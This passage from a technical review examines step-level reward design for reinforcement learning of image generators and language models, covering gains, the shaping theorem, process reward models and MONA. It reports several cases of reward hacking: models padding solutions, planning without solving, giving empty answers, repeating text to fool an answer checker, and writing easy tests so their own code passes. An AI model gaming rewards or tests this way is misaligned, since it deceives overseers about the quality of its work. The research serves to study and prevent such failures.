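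Tong and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO themselves for comparison. They also tested the branching part of TempFlow-GRPO, which adds noise at one step, completes the image deterministically and uses the final score to credit that step. The TurningPoint-GRPO figures are for the stricter version.

| Reward | Method | Reward score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 3.86 | 0.88 |
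| GenEval | TempFlow-GRPO | 0.970 | 3.40 | 0.86 |
| GenEval | TurningPoint-GRPO | 0.973 | 3.98 | 0.87 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.958 | 3.46 | 0.69 |
| Text accuracy | TempFlow-GRPO | 0.969 | 2.76 | 0.63 |
| Text accuracy | TurningPoint-GRPO | 0.965 | 3.48 | 0.74 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 24.02 | 3.97 | 1.39 |
| PickScore | TempFlow-GRPO | 24.45 | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| PickScore | TurningPoint-GRPO | 24.67 | 3.99 | 1.44 |

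For all three rewards, TurningPoint-GRPO had a slightly higher DeQA score than Flow-GRPO, and DenseGRPO had a lower one. TurningPoint-GRPO and DenseGRPO both use gains from completed images, so gains alone do not explain DenseGRPO's loss of quality. Inaccurate predictions cannot explain why TempFlow-GRPO lost the most quality, because it scores only completed images.

Tong and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in the generated images. However, the original model scored 3.83 on DeQA, and every method scored lower after training on text accuracy. The less strict version of TurningPoint-GRPO fell to 3.25, while its text accuracy rose to 0.972. Tong and colleagues used a KL penalty a hundred times weaker than Deng and colleagues did, which makes it hard to compare quality between the two papers.

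Without any KL penalty, TurningPoint-GRPO reached about the same PickScore reward after 700 updates as Flow-GRPO did after 2,300. It also stayed ahead for the same training time. The comparisons do not include a version with gains alone, so it is unclear how much the turning points contribute. Only about 11% to 16% of the samples at a given step were turning points. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions* (2025) estimates the expected cumulative reward at every stage to account for longer-term effects, and reports higher image quality and less reward hacking.

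### Rewards from a single step

Completing the image at every step makes each update slower. *iGRPO* instead replaces the full sampling run with a single-step mapping, which gives an immediate reward at each denoising step. It reports convergence 10.2 times faster than Flow-GRPO and higher final alignment quality. Much of the speedup may come from avoiding the ten-step runs that Flow-GRPO needs for every reward. The abstract gives no held-out metric, so the result does not rule out over-optimisation.

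This success seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that one-step predictions did worse than Flow-GRPO. One difference may be that they rewarded gains, while *iGRPO* rewards the result of a single step. A gain is the difference between two predicted scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error is about 41% larger than that of either score. The real change between neighbouring states is usually small, so these errors can easily hide it. Rewarding the predicted score itself is less noisy, but Savani and colleagues warn against using that signal.

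### Ranking two versions of the same step

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of samples, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one than it was under the original model. Some versions for image generators do this at every denoising step and use the scores of predicted clean outputs to decide which sample is better.

Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, argue that this step reward is biased because the predicted score estimates the expected final reward, which reflects all the steps so far. They propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the score, which is the same idea as a gain. Their method, RDPO, combines this with a penalty that stops training from making the rejected samples more likely.

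The argument makes sense when the two samples come from different trajectories, because one may have started the step in a better state. In RDPO's published algorithm, however, both samples come from the same x_t, so subtracting the score before the step from both later scores cannot change their order. If the score before the step is 0.5 and the two scores after it are 0.6 and 0.7, the gains are 0.1 and 0.2, and the second sample ranks higher either way. The printed formula subtracts the later score from the earlier one, which would reverse the ranking if taken literally.

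RDPO nevertheless outperformed the earlier methods in Wu and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about animals, with an aesthetic score as the reward. The original model scored 5.79, and the best earlier method, which ranks samples by predicted score, reached 6.96. RDPO reached 7.28 with the new step reward alone and 7.80 with the penalty added. If the algorithm ran as printed, the improvement from 6.96 to 7.28 must have come from something other than the subtraction.

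They also tested the step rewards without training. At every step, they drew several candidates for the next state, kept the one with the highest step reward, and scored the finished image. The aesthetic score was 5.79 without selection. Selecting by the ordinary one-step score raised it to 6.02 with 8 candidates and 6.17 with 32. Selecting by the new step reward raised it to 6.24 and 6.40. But here too, all candidates at a step come from the same state, so the two rewards should have led to the same choice.

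One-step scores therefore contain useful information about the finished image's score. This does not guarantee better images, because the same aesthetic model chose the candidates and judged the results. When Wu and colleagues trained RDPO on one reward model and evaluated it with others, most scores rose. The exception was the aesthetic score, which fell from 5.61 to 5.34 when they trained on HPSv2, even though the HPSv2 score rose from 27.77 to 28.29 and ImageReward rose from 0.69 to 0.99.

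## Whether rewarding improvement instead of level removes the incentive

A step into a state with an inflated predicted score has a large gain, and later steps have losses that cancel it once the finished image turns out worse than predicted. Savani and colleagues rely on this cancellation when they write that maximising the gains is equivalent to maximising the improvement from the starting noise to the final image. That is true of the total, but their method doesn't train each step on the total, so the step into the inflated state receives the gain and other steps receive the losses.

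### The shaping theorem

Reinforcement learning researchers studied extra rewards of this kind long before diffusion models. A robot that has to reach a distant goal may wander for a long time before it earns any reward, so trainers often add small rewards for progress. Wiewiora (2011) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that arbitrary extra rewards can distract a learner from the real task. If the robot earns a point for every move towards the goal and loses none for moving away, it can collect points forever by going round in circles.

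Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Take any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and for every move from state s to state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the task shrinks a reward for each step of delay. A policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is then also optimal without them. The theorem has a converse too. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task.

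The theorem holds because the extra rewards telescope. If the potential is zero at the end, their discounted sum from state s onwards is −Φ(s), because all the later potentials cancel. No action taken in s can change Φ(s), so every action there loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Rewarding each step's gain in predicted score fits this pattern exactly. Image generation has a fixed number of steps and no discount, so γ = 1. Let the final score r_0 be the only real reward, and let the potential be the predicted score r_t for an unfinished state and zero for a finished image. The reward for a step from x_t to x_{t−1} is then r_{t−1} − r_t, and the reward for the last step is r_0 + 0 − r_1, so every step's reward equals its gain. The theorem allows any potential, so even if the predicted scores were random numbers, the best policy would still be the one whose final images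 score highest.

However, the theorem applies only to a learner that maximises the sum of all later rewards, so training has to credit each action with its return-to-go. Savani and colleagues' standard method credits each step only with its own gain, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The safe extra reward would then be 0·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits the score of the new state.

### Four ways to credit the first step

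Suppose a generator has two steps and its starting noise, x_2, has a predicted score r_2 of 0.3. Choice A leads to a state with a predicted score of 0.9, but the finished image scores only 0.5. Choice B leads to a state with a predicted score of 0.5, and the finished image scores 0.8.

| Credit for the first step | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum of later scores | r_1 + r_0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
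| Immediate score | r_1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Immediate gain | r_1 − r_2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Summed gains | r_0 − r_2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Only summed gains give B more credit, and the margin of 0.3 is exactly the difference between the final scores.

Under immediate gain, A's second step receives a penalty of 0.4. But if every continuation after A's first step ends near 0.5, the second step cannot avoid the loss, and the first step, which could have, is rewarded. Normalisation does not fix this. In a group of only these two trajectories, Savani and colleagues' joint normalisation gives the first steps advantages of +1.17 for A and +0.07 for B. Deng and colleagues normalise each step separately, which gives +1 for A and −1 for B.

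The same thing happens in the earlier toy case with reward 1 − x² + 0.1x. From pure noise the prediction is 0, which scores 1. A first step to x_t = 0 at t = 0.5 keeps the predicted score at 1, a gain of 0, while a step to x_t = 1 lowers it to 0.17, a gain of −0.83. The finished outputs have an average reward of 0 from the first state and 0.096 from the second. The summed gains are therefore −1 and about −0.90, so the second state correctly ranks higher. Immediate gain would rank the first state higher, even though its outcome is still undecided.

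Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a discounted version of the raw sum in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*. After each step they score a one-step prediction, and they credit the step with that score plus the discounted scores of all later predictions. They include the later scores to avoid a short-sighted policy that greedily pursues the immediate score. Adding later scores does not help in the example, because A gets 0.9 + 0.5γ and B gets 0.5 + 0.8γ, so A scores higher for every discount factor γ up to 1. With ten steps and γ close to 1, the final image supplies only one of the ten scores credited to the first step.

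The improvements Shao and colleagues report are consistent with this, because a raw sum is misleading only when the predicted and final scores rank the choices differently, which may be uncommon in their runs. They also changed how GRPO normalises advantages, which could account for some of the improvement.

Turning points are a partial move towards summed gains. Tong and colleagues have a separate rule for the first step because no step comes before it. The first step receives the summed gains if its own gain has the same sign as the overall change in score, and its immediate gain otherwise. In the example both choices qualify, so A correctly gets 0.2 and B gets 0.5. But if A's finished image had scored 0.2 instead of 0.5, the overall change would be negative, and A would receive its immediate gain of 0.6, which is more than B's credit. The rule therefore fails to correct the early score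 when that score is most misleading. This may happen less often in practice, since Tong and colleagues score fully denoised images, not blurred predictions.

### Immediate gain and immediate score give the same average update

It may seem odd that immediate gain and immediate score fail in the same way, since subtracting the earlier score is the whole point of a gain. The explanation is a short derivation, which is not a result that Savani and colleagues report. For each step, policy-gradient training multiplies the credit by ∇log π(x_{t−1} | x_t), the change in the weights that makes the sampled step more likely. Here π is the generator's distribution over next states. With immediate gain as the credit, the average update from that step is

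E[(r_{t−1} − r_t)·∇log π] = E[r_{t−1}·∇log π] − E[r_t·∇log π]

Hold x_t fixed in the last term. Then r_t is a constant, and what remains is the average of ∇log π over all possible next states:

∫ π·∇log π dx_{t−1} = ∫ ∇π dx_{t−1} = ∇1 = 0

The last term vanishes, so the average update is the same as the one from the immediate score. A quantity that can be subtracted without changing the average update is called a baseline. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove that this works for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action.

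The derivation assumes that:

- r_t depends only on x_t, the prompt and the current weights, and not on the next state. A deterministic completion from x_t satisfies this.
- The samples come from the model that is being updated.
- The trainer treats the scores as fixed numbers and does not differentiate through them.
- The update has not yet gone through GRPO's clipping and rescaling.

Clipping and rescaling can make the two rules behave differently. Dividing by the standard deviation at each step changes the relative weight of the steps, because gains and scores vary by different amounts. Clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, and a sample with a high score can have a negative gain. But joint normalisation subtracts the same number from every trajectory in the group, so it cannot give a first step extra credit for its own trajectory ending well.

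Gains can still be useful because they are less noisy. Suppose that before some step the predicted scores of different trajectories have a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the step adds an independent change with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance of the immediate score is 0.0104 and that of the gain is 0.0004, so the gain has 1/26 of the variance and the same average update. On this account, gains speed up learning without changing what the generator learns to do. This would also explain why Deng and colleagues found that rewarding completed scores directly, without the subtraction, also beat Flow-GRPO.

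The same derivation applies to summed gains. They telescope to r_0 − r_t, and since r_t is a baseline, the average update is the same as with the final score alone. Inflating a prediction therefore brings no reward on average, however wrong the predictions are. But this rule is Flow-GRPO's original reward with less noise, and it loses much of the step-by-step information that was the reason for using gains.

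Summed gains are noisier when more steps are left. Suppose each of the ten independent changes in score in the earlier example has variance σ². At the first step, summed gains have a variance of 10σ², as much as the final score, because r_T is the same for the whole group. This falls to 5σ² with five steps left and to σ² at the last step. Immediate gain has a variance of σ² throughout. Summed gains would therefore need about ten times as many samples to judge a first step equally precisely, and the early steps settle the layout. However, more samples reduce only noise, not bias. Schulman and colleagues call bias the more pernicious problem because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

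### Discounting later gains

A compromise is to credit a step with its own gain in full and with later gains at a discount. With n steps left, including the current one, the credit is

g_t + γ·g_{t−1} + γ²·g_{t−2} + … + γ^(n−1)·g_1

where g_t = r_{t−1} − r_t. Collecting the terms that contain each score gives

γ^(n−1)·r_0 + (1 − γ)·(r_{t−1} + γ·r_{t−2} + … + γ^(n−2)·r_1) − r_t

The last term is the baseline again, and the other weights add to 1. At γ = 0, all the weight is on the next predicted score, so the expression equals the immediate gain. At γ = 1, all the weight is on the final score. At γ = 0.95 with ten steps left, the final score has a weight of 0.63 and the nine intermediate scores share the remaining 0.37.

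In the two-step example, B gets more credit than A once γ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. Longer trajectories need a γ closer to 1. Suppose A's inflated score of 0.9 and B's score of 0.5 last for all the intermediate steps. With ten steps and γ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.63, and B gets more credit than A, 0.69 to 0.65 before subtracting the baseline. With forty steps and the same γ, the weight falls to 0.14, and A gets more credit, 0.85 to 0.54. Keeping the weight at 0.63 over forty steps would require a γ of about 0.988.

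The shaping theorem doesn't cover this compromise either, because it requires the discount in the sum to match the one inside each extra reward. With γ = 0.95, the reward for an intermediate step would have to be 0.95·r_{t−1} − r_t instead of the plain difference, and all the intermediate scores would then cancel.

Schulman and colleagues introduced this kind of weighting as generalised advantage estimation, writing λ for what Savani and colleagues call γ. They tested it on simulated robots learning to walk or stand up, using a separate network to predict future reward. Values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. With λ = 0, which corresponds to immediate gain, they found the bias prohibitively large, although they mention other groups that made one-step methods work on smaller problems. An episode in their robot tasks could last 2,000 time steps, so the network's errors may have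 mattered far more than they do over ten denoising steps.

Savani and colleagues tested discounted later gains, hoping to credit early steps for improvements that only show up later, as when a composition makes good detail possible. The test used γ = 0.95, PickScore as the reward and prompts from GenEval, and it found no significant improvement.

That result is the most direct evidence available on whether immediate gains do harm, and it suggests that any harm was small. However, it comes from a single setting and compares only the training reward, not a held-out metric. Discounting also adds noise, which could have offset any benefit from lower bias.

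It is also unclear what the experiment compared. The text describes discounted future gains, but the printed formula adds up g_t, g_{t+1}, g_{t+2} and so on. The paper numbers steps down to 0, so the terms after g_t are gains from earlier steps. Those gains are fixed before the current step happens, so they are also a baseline. If the code followed the printed formula, the experiment compared immediate gain with a noisier version of itself, and we would expect little difference between them. The formula may only be a misprint.

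### When the predicted score is accurate

A defender of immediate gains can reply that the example assumes its conclusion, because it gives A a predicted score of 0.9 when the state is only worth 0.5, an error a good predictor would not make.

The reply is correct if each predicted score equals the value of its state. In that case, A's first state scores 0.5 and B's scores 0.8. If the generator picks them equally often, the starting noise has a value of 0.65, not 0.3. The immediate gains are then −0.15 and +0.15, and the second steps gain zero. These are the true advantages, how much better or worse each choice is than the generator's average behaviour from the same state. Schulman and colleagues note that using the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise in the gradient estimate. With perfect predictions, then, immediate gain is the best of the four rules.

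With imperfect predictions, write r_t = V(x_t) + e(x_t), where V is the value and e the error. The average update under immediate gain is the correct one plus

E[e(x_{t−1})·∇log π(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

so training also moves towards next states whose scores are too high. An error shared by all the states reachable from x_t drops out, again as a baseline. Harm comes from errors that differ between them. In the example the error is +0.4 for A and −0.3 for B, a difference of 0.7, which outweighs B's real lead of 0.3. Neighbouring states probably share most of their error, but their real difference in value is small as well.

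The value of a state is the average value of the states that can follow it, so if the values are accurate, the average gain from any state should be zero. Researchers could check this. Deng and colleagues' plots show late losses instead, so their completed scores overstated what the random sampler would go on to produce. If the loss was about the same from every state, it did little harm to the ranking, but it still shows that a completed score is not automatically the value.

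Which value matters also depends on how people will use the generator. Savani and colleagues train with a random sampler, but people normally use a deterministic one afterwards. If no more noise is added, a full deterministic completion gives the exact value of a state. A's score of 0.9 would then belong to an image that the generator can produce, and the drop to 0.5 would come from noise added only during training, so choosing A could be right. The completion may not match the final image exactly, since Tong and colleagues, for example, train with ten steps and generate the final images with forty. Even so, deterministic sampling after training is a good reason to complete the image before computing gains, and this fits Deng and colleagues' result that full completion worked better than one-step prediction.

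### The argument from diminishing returns

The guarantee that Savani and colleagues cite for maximising each gain separately does not require accurate values. It comes from a theory of submodular scores, which have diminishing returns. For example, a security camera covers less new floor area when more cameras are already in place. If adding a camera never reduces coverage, choosing the camera with the largest immediate gain each time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of cameras.

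*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends such guarantees to problems where each decision can depend on what earlier ones revealed. Kveton, Rao and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Adaptive Submodular Policy Optimization* to train policies, including language models. Their update credits each action only with its immediate reward. Savani and colleagues point out that their objective has the same form if they use fresh samples and raw gains.

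It is doubtful that the theory applies to denoising. Cameras can be installed in any order, but a generator has to determine where an object is before it can determine the object's texture. The theory also requires that the score never falls, and it does fall in Savani and colleagues' example. This requirement would also rule out choice A, because a predicted score of 0.9 would guarantee a final score of at least 0.9.

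The paper relies on its training results and the shrinking average size of the gains instead of a formal check. The average ignores signs, so a loss of 0.4 counts the same as a gain of 0.4. By this measure, choice A, with changes of 0.6 and then 0.4, shows diminishing returns, while choice B, with changes of 0.2 and then 0.3, does not.

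## The same problem in text generation

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem. If the trainer knows the correct answer, a simple program can check the finished solution, but a reward of 0 or 1 at the end does not show which steps helped. Trainers therefore want to score partial solutions, as they do with half-finished images.

The partial solution is the intermediate state, and trainers commonly forecast its result in one of two ways. They can use a process reward model, which scores the latest step given the question and the steps so far. Or they can stop the model partway through its reasoning, make it answer immediately, and check that answer.

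Some process reward models predict whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. Training labels can make these models too optimistic. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the step correct if any attempt succeeded. A step from which one attempt in ten succeeds would still be labelled correct 57% of the time.

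Partial solutions in text differ from predicted images in two ways. A predicted image averages many possible images, whereas a partial solution is ordinary text. A model that writes from left to right also keeps every word of the partial solution in the finished one. The score therefore has no Jensen gap, but it can still be wrong if the process reward model misjudges the text or the generating model continues differently than the forecast assumes.

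Image generators also take a fixed number of steps, while a language model controls how many it writes. Adding 0.1 to the score of every step therefore changes every image's total by the same amount and has no effect on training. With a language model, the same change would reward writing more steps, and subtracting 0.1 would reward writing fewer.

### Adding up step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the process reward model's score for every step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and then got worse.

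The model had learned to pad its solutions. In one example, when asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93) without carrying them out, then added single words and an emoji. These additions scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still increased the total, which reached 146. The total is a raw sum of scores, as in the previous section, but here the model also controls how many scores are added.

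Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two rules, Clip and Delta, to stop this. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score r and replaces any positive result with zero, which gives min(r − η, 0). Delta subtracts the next step's score from each score, which gives r_k − r_{k+1} for step k. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets zero because the final answer already has its own reward. The table applies both rules to a made-up four-step solution.

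| Step | Score | Clip (η = 0.7) | Delta | Delta, summed from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | – |

If the model inserts ten filler steps, each scoring 0.9, before the last step, the plain total rises from 3.2 to 12.2, but the totals under Clip and Delta stay the same. If each filler step scores only 0.2, Clip subtracts 0.5 per filler step.

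Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas a gain subtracts the previous step's score. Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, the later scores cancel and leave the step's own score, as the last column shows. Each step except the last is therefore credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer. The formula does not reward progress, although the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta as emphasising incremental progress.

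A step with an inflated score can therefore still get credit for it under Delta, but the damage is limited. In Gao, Xu and colleagues' runs, a correct answer was worth 5 and a step's score at most 1. So if the chance of a correct answer is over 20 percentage points higher after one step than after another, the first step gets more credit on average, however wrong the scores are.

With Clip and Delta together, accuracy on MATH reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone. Across six models, the two rules changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose its most likely next word. When it sampled words at random, they raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The rules stopped the padding, but the step scores then added little to the answer reward.

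### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to summing the step scores. Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step. It credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores more weight, so that it can run on standard training code.

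The paper illustrates the difference with a real solution that has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, several of them wrong. The table shows the credit for each step, calculated with the exact minimum, before the trainer subtracts a baseline.

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
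| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (calculation) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (calculation) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (calculation) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (calculation) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (calculation) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (calculation) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The sum strongly reinforces planning and discourages calculation, even when the calculation is right, as in step 4. Models trained with the sum learned to plan without solving anything. In one example, the model listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never worked out its value. With the minimum, this failed solution gets no positive credit anywhere.

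Using the minimum also removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can never raise it. But a solution is never penalised for leaving steps out, and can score higher by doing so. If the solution in the table had stopped after its planning steps, its minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70.

This may help explain the remaining failure. When Cheng and colleagues used only process rewards, training eventually produced responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or empty responses, starting at about update 270 in the main run. They attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without access to what follows and so cannot detect when a harmless remark is the whole response.

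In another failure, the model wrote responses as a single, very long step. Cheng and colleagues split responses into steps at blank lines, and an early version of their baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to leave out the blank lines. A baseline that averages over tokens (word fragments) fixed this.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, also found that a model learned to give empty answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only process reward scores. With one process reward model, each solution's reward was its lowest step score. The reward reached its maximum within 100 updates while accuracy fell to zero, because the trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

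With another process reward model, which judged solutions by the score of the last step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so about 43% of the increase depended on wording. AIME problems are probably too hard for such a small model, so accuracy had little room to improve. The experiment shows that scores can rise without better reasoning, but it doesn't show how often this happens on problems the model can learn to solve.

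### Collapse and accuracy in PURE

Summed rewards caused training to collapse at update 25, even when Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Runs that used the minimum instead of the sum remained stable for more than 200 updates.

A different collapse occurred in a run that combined the minimum with answer rewards and doubled the process rewards. At update 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed. The reward for the finished output was also flawed, since it accepted solutions despite their repetition.

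The next table shows the average percentage accuracy on the five benchmarks. For the combined reward, Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for only a tenth of the roughly 8,000 training problems.

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward | Process reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

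Process rewards also sped up learning. On one benchmark, runs that used them reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates as runs that used the answer reward alone. The few known answers kept training stable, which matters more than the differences in final accuracy.

Those differences are less certain than they look. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, so the process reward column leaves out the later collapse into empty answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the five-point advantage from combining the rewards comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combined rewards and 60.0% without. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% and 45.3%.

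### Process rewards in 2026

The evidence for process reward models is clearer when they choose between finished solutions than when they are used in training. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, one such model chose from 1,860 GPT-4 solutions per problem and picked a correct answer for 78.2% of MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored only whole solutions. Selection can favour solutions that the reward model overrates, as it does with images, but it can only choose from what the generator already writes. Training changes what the generator writes, so it can make padding or empty answers common even if they were rare at first.

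According to the current version of the survey, which covers work from 2026, researchers still disagree about whether training needs process rewards. Some report benefits, while others find that checking the final answer is enough. Combining the two kinds of reward is common. Some methods use step scores only to compare solutions that already have the correct answer, so a wrong solution cannot rank above a correct one because its steps score well.

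*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards can teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, listing process reward models as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer and citing the shaping theorem in their favour. The theorem's guarantee covers differences in score that cancel over the rest of the solution. However, the padding reported by Gao, Xu and colleagues and the planning without solving reported in PURE came from adding up the scores themselves.

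Better process reward models may reduce the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains them without labelled steps or known answers, and reports that reward hacking became rarer and less severe but did not disappear.

### Rewarding progress

Another approach rewards a step for how much it improves the chance of a correct answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) measure this chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution before and after the step. The credit for a step is the chance that the model being trained will reach the right answer, plus α times the change in the prover's chance of doing so.

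The prover has to differ from the model being trained. If they were the same, the progress term would be the model's own advantage, which training on final answers already estimates, so it would add no new information. The term is zero at every step if the prover can solve the problem from any point or if it always fails.

Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose p is 0.10 after a good step and 0.02 after a bad one. The gap between the prover's success probabilities is then 0.08 with one attempt and about 0.27 with four. On an easier problem, where p is 0.5 after a good step and 0.3 after a bad one, a prover with 32 attempts almost always succeeds after either step, so its success rate can't be used to distinguish them.

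In the experiments, a trained network predicted the prover's progress. Rewarding this predicted progress together with correct answers raised accuracy by more than 7% over a trained outcome reward alone, with about a sixth of the samples. The best prover was a 2-billion-parameter model, even for training a 9-billion-parameter one.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step for the prover's chance of success instead of for how much the step changed that chance. The model then began its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that made no progress but earned credit because the prover already had a good chance. Only one of the four solutions they print reaches the right answer.

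This result qualifies the earlier argument about images, in which immediate gain and immediate score gave the same average update. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the two are also equivalent here when training can compare every possible step, and attribute the difference to noise in real training. One likely reason is that chances of success are never negative, so training on a small sample reinforces whatever the model happens to write, and a common opening becomes more common. Reducing noise can therefore change the result of training as well as its speed.

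*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses forced early answers to measure progress. It divides a long chain of reasoning into episodes, such as separate attempts at the problem. To estimate the chance of success at a given point, it ends the reasoning there and makes the model give its best answer. For each episode, the model receives a bonus based on the change in this chance, in addition to the reward for a correct final answer.

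A forced answer resembles a one-step prediction of a clean image, but it is a real answer that a program can check. Some error remains because the model would normally have continued. For example, if an episode sets up a good method, and the chance of a correct forced answer stays at 0.2 during the setup and rises to 0.8 after the calculation, the setup itself gets no bonus. Padding gets no bonus either, because the bonuses add up to the final chance minus the initial one, which cannot exceed 1.

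Qu and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It improved on the original model by two to three times as much as final-answer rewards alone did, and it used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. The results are good evidence that progress rewards can help when the forecast comes from checked answers, but they do not show how well the method would work with a learned judge that makes mistakes.

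### Models that predict the whole answer at every step

Masked diffusion language models work more like image generators. They start with a sequence of blanks, called masks, and predict all the missing words at once. The sampler keeps some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, masks the rest again and repeats. Every step therefore produces a complete predicted answer, so a program can check one long before generation ends.

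Early text predictions can also mix possible outputs, as the blurred image does, though the mixture is made of real words. Suppose the only possible outputs are "New York" and "Los Angeles", with equal chance. If the model fills both positions at once and samples each word independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York", which no finished output should contain. Once the sampler fixes the first word, the model can predict the second correctly.

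Early predictions can also be better than the final output. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that correct answers often appeared partway through generation and that later steps then overwrote them. They proposed taking a vote among the answers from different steps, and also trained models with a reward for keeping the meaning of intermediate answers consistent. This reward does not require known answers, but a model can also satisfy it by settling early on a wrong answer. This parallels the earlier toy case with reward x², where the predicted score favoured early commitment. Adding a reward for correct answers reduces the risk.

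Ordinary training masks words at random, whereas generation reveals them in an order that depends on the model's confidence. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on the sequence of states it goes through during generation, using rewards for the complete answers it predicts along the way. The researchers also changed the sampler so that it can mask a word again if the model later becomes less sure of it.

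A correct intermediate answer is more useful than a high-scoring predicted image, because the program has checked an answer the system could return immediately. But if the system always returns its last answer, rewarding earlier ones can still favour solutions that reach the right answer and then end on a wrong one. The safety of the reward therefore depends on whether the system can stop early or vote among its answers.

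### When the forecast is the safeguard

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use forecasts to decide the reward in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An overseer, such as a person or a trusted model, judges how good each action is likely to be for the future. Training credits the action with its immediate reward and this judgement, and ignores everything that happens later. This is nearly the opposite of what the examples so far suggest, which is that forecasts are the weak point and finished outputs should decide the reward.

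In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy ones. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them. Passing the tests later could not increase the reward for writing them, and the model did not learn to make them easy.

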